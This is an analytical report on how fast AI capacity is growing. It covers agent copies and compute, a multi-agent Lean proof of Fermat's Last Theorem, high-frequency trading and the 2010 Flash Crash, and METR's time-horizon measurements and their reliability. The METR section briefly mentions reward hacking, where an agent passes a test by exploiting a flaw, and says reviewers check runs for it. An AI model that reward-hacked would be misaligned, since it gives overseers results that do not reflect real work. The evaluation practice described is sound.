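The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI bases the 4.6-fold figure on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does.

The price figures are the least certain. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices also fall when competition cuts profits, but that doesn't let anyone run more copies on the same chips. Thompson points out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to use. So although copies of last year's best model quickly get cheaper, copies of this year's may be no cheaper than last year's were when it was new.

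### Forethought's estimate

Forethought gets its 25-fold growth by multiplying two factors:

10 (copies per unit of computing power) × 2.5 (computing power for running them) = 25

The 2.5-fold estimate agrees well with Epoch AI's later figures, but the evidence for the tenfold estimate is weaker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports it partly with prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. The paper also cites training trends. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together amount to more than tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Very roughly, each doubling of effective compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability.

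The price argument counts better hardware twice. Prices fell partly because chips do more per dollar, and the factor of 2.5 already includes that improvement. Dividing Thompson's range of 5 to 10 by Epoch AI's 1.49 for chips leaves 3.4 to 6.7, and competition accounts for some of that. The training argument avoids the double counting, but it works only while training compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain of the factor of 10, and the number of copies would grow 7.5-fold a year.

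Forethought thinks 25 is, if anything, too low. Developers can use their resources to make the copies smarter rather than more numerous, and presumably would whenever that was worth more. Improvements made after the main training, which Anthropic informally estimates at threefold a year, would raise the figure to 75.

A bigger assumption is that the copies can do research at all. Forethought applies its growth rate from the point at which AI's total research effort matches that of people. It expects this within two decades, and perhaps well within one. Until then, extra copies don't help with tasks the model can't do.

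Forethought's claim that AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort is easy to misread. The figure is one growth rate divided by the other (2,400% a year over 4% is 600). The ratio of AI effort to human effort grows about 24-fold a year (25/1.04). Without any efficiency gains, it would grow 2.4-fold a year (2.5/1.04), doubling every nine and a half months. The evidence that the ratio is growing exponentially is therefore good, but the annual factor could be anywhere from 2.4 to 24 or more.

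### When more copies save time

A thousand copies can do a thousand separate jobs in the time one copy takes to do one. Whether they can finish a single job sooner depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If one worker would need time *T* for the whole job and time *C* for the critical path alone, *N* equally fast workers need at least the larger of *T*/*N* and *C*. Sandberg identifies the limit *C* as the cause of Amdahl's law.

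For example, take a job with 1,000 days of work and a critical path of ten days. A hundred workers could finish it in ten days at best, and adding another 9,900 would not make it any faster. A hundred workers who were each ten times as fast could finish in one day, because speed also shortens the critical path.

A mathematical proof can have a short critical path for its size, as long as someone writes down the intermediate statements first. One agent can then use a statement to prove a theorem while another is still proving the statement.

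In August 2026, Anthropic used this approach to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the task was to write out every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Dozens of copies of Claude did this in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they proved about 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which the final proof uses, and wrote 13 million lines of code. They produced about 6 billion tokens, or 6,300 per second, which is as much text as 2,300 good typists would produce working around the clock. Even the low estimate of the world's capacity is about 80,000 times that rate.

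Having many agents was not enough, because in early attempts they soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University group DAPLab (2026) describes as built around a single tree of statements linked by proofs. The tree showed the agents what still needed proving and which results depended on it. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones.

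The agents badly overestimated how long the work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish Mazur's theorem, a major component. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. They had expected another component, Ribet's theorem, to take months, but completed the case they needed within the 11 days.

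In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to do the same job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that his grant lasts five years, 166 times as long as Claude's 11 days. That ratio overstates Claude's advantage, because five years was the planned length of the project and Claude adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. Most of Claude's code is also not yet in a form that Lean's main library would accept. Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation, the translation of proofs into code, can now do.

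Anthropic reports that its researchers also tried a smaller project, in which agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions worked together through Prove2Me. In three days, the agents completed a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The two projects differ too much in difficulty to show how the elapsed time depends on the number of agents. Repeating one of them with ten times as many agents would be a better test.

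In both cases it helped that Lean can check a proof instantly, without an experiment or a human referee. When Wiles presented his original proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

Copies can also try many approaches at once when nobody knows which will work. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents in showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 10,000 are almost certain to. But copies of the same model are not fully independent, and they may all overlook the same idea.

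Extra AI copies help much less with work that has to wait for the outside world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of drug trials in people and experiments that have to follow one another. Forethought's model of technological progress also assumes that discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out, and that each researcher added in parallel contributes less. In this model, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

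The paper still rates such a decade as more likely than not. It predicts that AI will design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations, and it notes that fast progress in mathematics or computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. That may be right about average progress across fields, but a faster average would do little for a patient waiting for a drug trial to finish.

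### How long the growth can last

The supply of copies is limited by data centres and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, which implies that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year.

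In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold, by about 2036 AI will need as much electricity as the whole world uses today, around 3,500 gigawatts on average. Growth at the present rate can therefore continue for at most about ten more years, unless chips become efficient much faster or the world builds power stations extraordinarily fast.

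Money could run short sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year. Four more years of that growth would raise it from an annual rate of $40 billion to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US GDP.

Demand has not been the constraint so far. Epoch AI used several rough indicators, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and found that demand was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to meet it grew 3.4-fold.

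AI computing power would keep growing exponentially even if spending levelled off. Sales now grow 2.5-fold a year because each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before and buyers spend about 1.7 times as many dollars. With flat spending, better chips alone would double computing power every 1.7 years, once growth in the installed stock had slowed to match growth in sales. The ratio of computing power to human researchers would then grow about 43% a year, and more efficient models would add to that.

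Sandberg's S-curves suggest this slower growth could last a long time. At 49% a year, the 20 orders of magnitude in his median estimate would take 115 years, and the five he thought 95% likely would take 29 years. Growth would take longer near the end, as the curve levelled off. His data date from 2006 or earlier.

Sandberg also estimates that today's components switch only about five orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary matter allows. The other 15 orders of magnitude, if they are ever achieved, will have to come mostly from cheaper computation, which would allow many more copies without making each one run faster.

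## Financial trading, where machines passed human speed first

In many trades, the first to arrive takes everything and running more copies of a program doesn't help, so trading firms have spent decades cutting latency. High-frequency trading is buying and selling by programs that react within thousandths or millionths of a second.

For every share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Whenever the book changes, the exchange sends out a price message. A trading firm's program reads the message, applies its rule and sends back an order to buy, sell or cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes the order's path through the exchange. A gateway checks the order, a sequencer puts the orders for each share into a single line, and a matching engine processes them one at a time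 and sends out the new state of the book, which starts the next loop. If two firms want the same offer, the one whose order is ahead in the line can take all of it.

### Response times since 2000

People on trading floors and at desks still made most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s. Even a quick trader needed about a second to read a price and act on it. By 2019, programs accounted for 92% of US share trading by volume, according to an estimate in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

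| Year | What the figure measures | Time | Human reaction time (231 ms) divided by this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | A person reading a price and placing an order | 1 second or more | – |
| 2005 | Median life of a price discrepancy between Chicago and New York | 97 ms | 2.4 |
| 2011 | The same | 7 ms | 33 |
| 2015 | Fastest reaction on the London Stock Exchange | 29 microseconds | 8,000 |

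The drop from one second in 2000 to 29 microseconds in 2015 is about 15 halvings, or one a year. Human reaction times stayed the same, so the gap ratio doubled about once a year, consistent with the strong version of the claim. The gap difference hardly changed after 2011, because machines had already cut 224 of the 231 ms.

This rate is rough because the figures measure different things. The 2011 and 2015 figures alone would suggest a halving every six months, but the 2011 figure includes the time a signal takes to travel between two cities, while the 2015 figure comes from a single exchange.

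Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that firms had competed over milliseconds a decade earlier and now competed over microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A thousandfold drop in ten years is also about one halving a year. At that pace, the 29 microseconds of 2015 would have become about 450 nanoseconds by 2021 and 14 by 2026. Light travels about four metres in 14 nanoseconds, so by then cable length inside the exchange's building would limit further gains.

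### Why profits per opportunity did not fall

The figures for 2005 and 2011 come from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015), which used exchange data precise to the millisecond. The paper studied a futures contract in Chicago and an investment fund in New York that both follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The two prices should move together, and over longer periods they do, but a Richmond Fed summary of the study explains that the correlation disappears over a single millisecond. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first firm to notice can trade at the old price.

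Firms became 14 times faster at this trade between 2005 and 2011, cutting the median duration of a discrepancy from 97 ms to 7 ms, but the profit from each one stayed constant. Suppose news raises the value of a $500 share in the fund by 50 cents. Whoever buys at the old price first gains 50 cents, whether the race takes 97 ms or 7 ms. The profit depends on how far the price jumps, and speed only determines who gets it. In total, this one trade was worth an estimated $75 million or so a year.

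To measure such races across a whole market, Aquilina and colleagues needed records of the attempts that arrived too late. Ordinary market data omit these because they include only orders that changed the order book. The London Stock Exchange gave the researchers every message between traders and the exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including the replies that told firms they had failed. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered 350 companies. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to take the same offer, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first.

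Applying that last condition required knowing how fast a firm could respond to news of another firm's trade. The minimum was 29 microseconds, of which about 17 were the fastest firm's own reaction time and the other 12 were extra delay in the exchange's data feed.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. An average race was worth about £2. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide gives a total of around $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the definition of a race.

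Six firms won 82% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts. Much of their gain came from taking slower firms' offers before those firms could withdraw them. The slower firms cover the resulting losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, apart from fees, by an estimated 17%.

By 2015, the exchange's processing time had become a longer delay than a firm's own response time. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process an order and report the result, so a firm that responded in 29 microseconds completed the cycle in 179. Eliminating the firm's delay entirely would have shortened the cycle by only 16%. In about 4% of races, the order that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays in the gateways.

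### The limit set by light

Between cities, physics leaves little room for improvement. Chicago and the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey are roughly 1,200 km apart, and light travels about 300,000 km per second:

1,200 km / 300,000 km per second = 4 ms

A price discrepancy between Chicago and New Jersey must last at least 4 ms, because the Chicago price takes at least that long to reach New Jersey. Of the 7 ms duration in 2011, firms could therefore remove at most 3 ms more. This removable part had shrunk from 93 ms to 3 ms in six years, halving every 14 or 15 months. The total duration could not halve again, because 3.5 ms is below the 4 ms minimum.

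Most of what remained depended on the route and the material. Sandberg puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at about 70% of the speed of light, so the trip takes 5.7 ms even through a perfectly straight cable. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light but need a clear line of sight, so firms use chains of microwave links. Switching from fibre to radio gives a one-time saving of up to 1.7 ms. A firm whose signal already takes 4.1 ms can cut that time by at most another 2.4%, however much it spends.

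Firms still pay for gains that small because they beat rivals by even smaller margins. In London, the winning margin is usually 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels 1.5 to 3 km in that time, so a detour of that length would erase a firm's lead. Firms have rented space next to exchanges and even on the exchanges' roofs.

The distance also caps the gap ratio. A person in New Jersey who reacts to a price from Chicago needs 4 ms for the signal to arrive and 231 ms to press a button. A machine that reacted instantly would still have to wait 4 ms for the signal, so it could be at most about 59 times faster. To act any sooner, it would have to predict the price before it arrived, and its success would depend on the quality of the forecast rather than the speed of its electronics.

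### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their report, which gives the sequence of events in New York time.

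Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades in Chicago. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to a target of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, when the company combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

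High-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers, and they accumulated about 3,300 contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the market's volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.

From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

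At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

Five seconds is about 20 human reaction times. In that time, a trader could look at a screen and press a button but could hardly work out what had happened, so programs probably did much of the new buying.

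Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had shut off automatically when prices moved too far, and people had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some traders switched to manual trading but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. So few real offers were left that some orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which dealers never expected anyone to accept, and shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

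CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the blame placed on the mutual fund's sale because its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The sale was a major cause when measured against net sales by investors who were not just trading in and out. The regulators put those net sales at about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, of which the fund's program accounted for some 35,000, or 44%.

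The high-frequency programs do not seem to have changed their behaviour in the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared individual E-Mini transactions on 6 May with those of the three previous days and found the same trading pattern, even as prices fell. Passing contracts on quickly is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers, but on 6 May the other buyers had nearly disappeared.

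### Price jumps too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happen every day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) describes the best-known study of them, published in 2013 by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues. Johnson's team searched US share data from 2006 to 2011 for moves in which a price changed at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such moves, about a dozen per trading day, and most were over too quickly for a person to act. A follow-up study found that price jumps become substantially more numerous once their duration drops below human response times. Johnson attributes the moves to fast programs reacting to one another. "There are relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do," he told Space Daily, so many of them start doing the same thing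 at once.

Later work casts doubt on that explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of the jumps, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. If few shares are on offer near the current price, a large order uses them up and continues at increasingly worse prices. The exchange completes this within milliseconds, even if a person placed the order.

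Henrichs and colleagues then studied 100 frequently traded shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, 81 of which were in both groups. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened before a typical jump, and the biggest price changes tended to follow small amounts of trading. Most jumps came just after the market opened or closed, when many traders are withdrawing offers. This evidence points more to a shortage of offers than to a chain reaction between programs, although the researchers do not rule out other causes.

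They counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 492 of the 2021 jumps happened on 28 January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, as a wave of investors who had bet on falling prices were forced to buy. Without that day, the number rose by a factor of 1.8 in seven years, far more slowly than the speed of trading programs.

Small price jumps may help cause larger crashes. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and recovered within twelve minutes, and official investigators found no single cause. Levine and colleagues counted 13 small share-price jumps in the three minutes before the plunge, compared with at most five in the same three minutes on each of the previous ten weekdays. They argue that trading programs detected the instability and moved money from shares into bonds. That is possible, but they examined only one crash, and whatever alarmed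 investors that morning could have caused both the jumps and the plunge.

### Simple programs and slow decisions

Most of the programs in these events were simple. The mutual fund's program followed one rule about volume. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities that firms race for as "sufficiently mechanical and obvious" that speed mostly decides who gets them. Some firms build their rules directly into hardware because it runs faster than software. Trading programs became faster than people long before machines could hold a conversation, and a language model would be too slow to compete in these races. The quickest one on the autumn 2026 leaderboard took 430 ms to begin a reply, about 15,000 times as long as the fastest London firm took to react in 2015.

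People still made the decisions that could wait, such as what to buy, how much risk to take and which program to use. At the mutual fund, people chose to sell $4.1 billion of contracts and picked a program that ignored the price. The fall took less than five minutes, but regulators did not release their full findings until 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

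People can't intervene in a fall that fast, but they can write rules in advance for machines to apply. The fall on 6 May did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended it to about 1,000 large companies and some funds.

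Cramton and colleagues propose slowing the market down at all times. Exchanges would collect orders and hold an auction every tenth of a second, with everyone trading at the same price. A firm that was 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. The rest of the time, firms would have to compete by offering better prices. People still couldn't respond to one auction before the next, since a tenth of a second is less than half a human reaction time.

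## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

The programs that won trading races could apply a rule within microseconds, but they could not do a job that takes a person an afternoon. AI agents respond far more slowly but can do much bigger jobs. Since March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published measurements of how big a job these agents can do. It tracks their time horizon, usually at a 50% chance of success.

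### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

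An AI agent then attempts every task six times, with a cap on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is:

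log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are 1.

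Suppose an agent attempts 25 tasks, five of each length, six times each:

| Task length in human time | Successes in 30 attempts | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 40% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 17% | 20% |

The best-fitting curve for these invented results is *p* = 60/(60 + *t*), with *t* in minutes, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The curve crosses 50% at 60 minutes, so the agent's time horizon is one hour. The agent still failed one in six attempts at the 15-minute tasks and succeeded in one in six at the four-hour tasks.

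That hour measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how fast or how long it works. A January 2026 note for METR, written by a main contributor to the original paper, says people commonly misread the figure as the length of time AIs can work independently (METR, 2026). METR doesn't report how long agents take, because that varies with the provider and the setup. It says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and need fewer steps.

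METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Running more copies of a model therefore doesn't automatically lengthen its time horizon.

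Trying again doesn't always help either. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to its time horizon then. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of spotting the successful ones, its success rate on these tasks would rise only from about a half to about two thirds.

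### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. The estimates below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which credits the news site The Information.

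| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
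| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew by a factor of 72,000 in about seven and a half years. That is roughly 16 doublings, or one every five to six months on average.

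METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For Time Horizon 1.1, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, and measured 14 models again. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but the recent one got shorter:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
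|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (range 162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row is weaker confirmation than it appears, because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The new tasks also made the line steeper, lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the estimated recent growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

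With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date. A single exponential would have the same doubling time throughout, so growth has probably sped up. Epoch AI looked for a similar speed-up in other measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, but it had little early data for that test.

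Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the older trend became outdated. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the next month, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. If the reported time horizon of a working week is right, it is at the top of her original range.

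By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the problem, with an upper end more than 12 times its lower end. That difference equals over a year of progress even if the time horizon doubles every four months.

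### The November update and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

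According to Faisal, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing tenfold a year. That doubling time falls between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the update supports the faster recent trend but doesn't show further acceleration. Some press coverage gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. It was seven, so the coverage makes the trend look steadier than it was.

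Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of what AI systems can do, its own researchers rated none of the designs better than borderline useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says more bluntly that METR's employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

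One likely reason for the difference is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder for a decision such as which research question to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

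Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations were a welcome change and that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Two such tasks aren't enough to show whether judgment is improving slowly or quickly. METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models to find out.

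### How far off the numbers could be

METR's estimates depend on how long tasks take people, but METR has few human timings for the long tasks that matter most today. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. People completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts supplied the lengths for 29% of all 228 tasks because METR had no valid timings for them. For the rest, METR typically had about four human attempts per task.

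METR has few tasks because good ones are expensive to make. In reply to the critical essay *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. The two versions of the task set also don't provide independent evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both, so a flaw in those tasks would affect both sets of results.

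Such errors change the growth rate only if they don't affect short and long tasks by the same factor. If every human time were twice what it should be, every time horizon would be too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. An error only in the long tasks would change the slope. For example, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the time horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR assumes, the later model's time horizon would be about half as long and the doubling time would be 5.8 months, which is slower but still exponential growth.

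*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested this more thoroughly. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, people who tried and failed, and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

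The time horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's workers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as one worker usually differs from another, all the time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress.

Some of the known biases work in opposite directions. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge a regular employee would bring to each task. But it also leaves failed attempts out of the average, and the people who fail would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for these attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

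METR's estimate of the doubling time could still be biased if it gave its harder tasks to better engineers. The times it recorded for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, so the newest models would have longer time horizons than METR reports, and growth would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

The statistical modelling adds smaller errors. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had just corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The estimates also depend on the software that runs the tests. When METR switched from its own system to one from the UK AI Security Institute, the estimate for GPT-4o on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though the estimates for most other models changed by less.

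### Why one tenfold step can be easier than another

On METR's chart, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to test whether the two steps are equally hard.

Nguyen and Fithian mainly used item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from exam results. A question counts as hard if even able students get it wrong. Nguyen and Fithian treated AI models as the students and tasks as the questions, then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a curve that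 could bend to fit the data.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The flat range mainly affects estimates for models from the GPT-4 period, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

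This doesn't refute the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. Release dates aren't used to fit the curves, so the formula can't be what makes time horizons grow steadily from year to year. Nguyen and Fithian also found that each model's general ability score, after rescaling, almost exactly matches the time horizon METR published for it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of overall ability at these tasks than of the length of task a model can finish.

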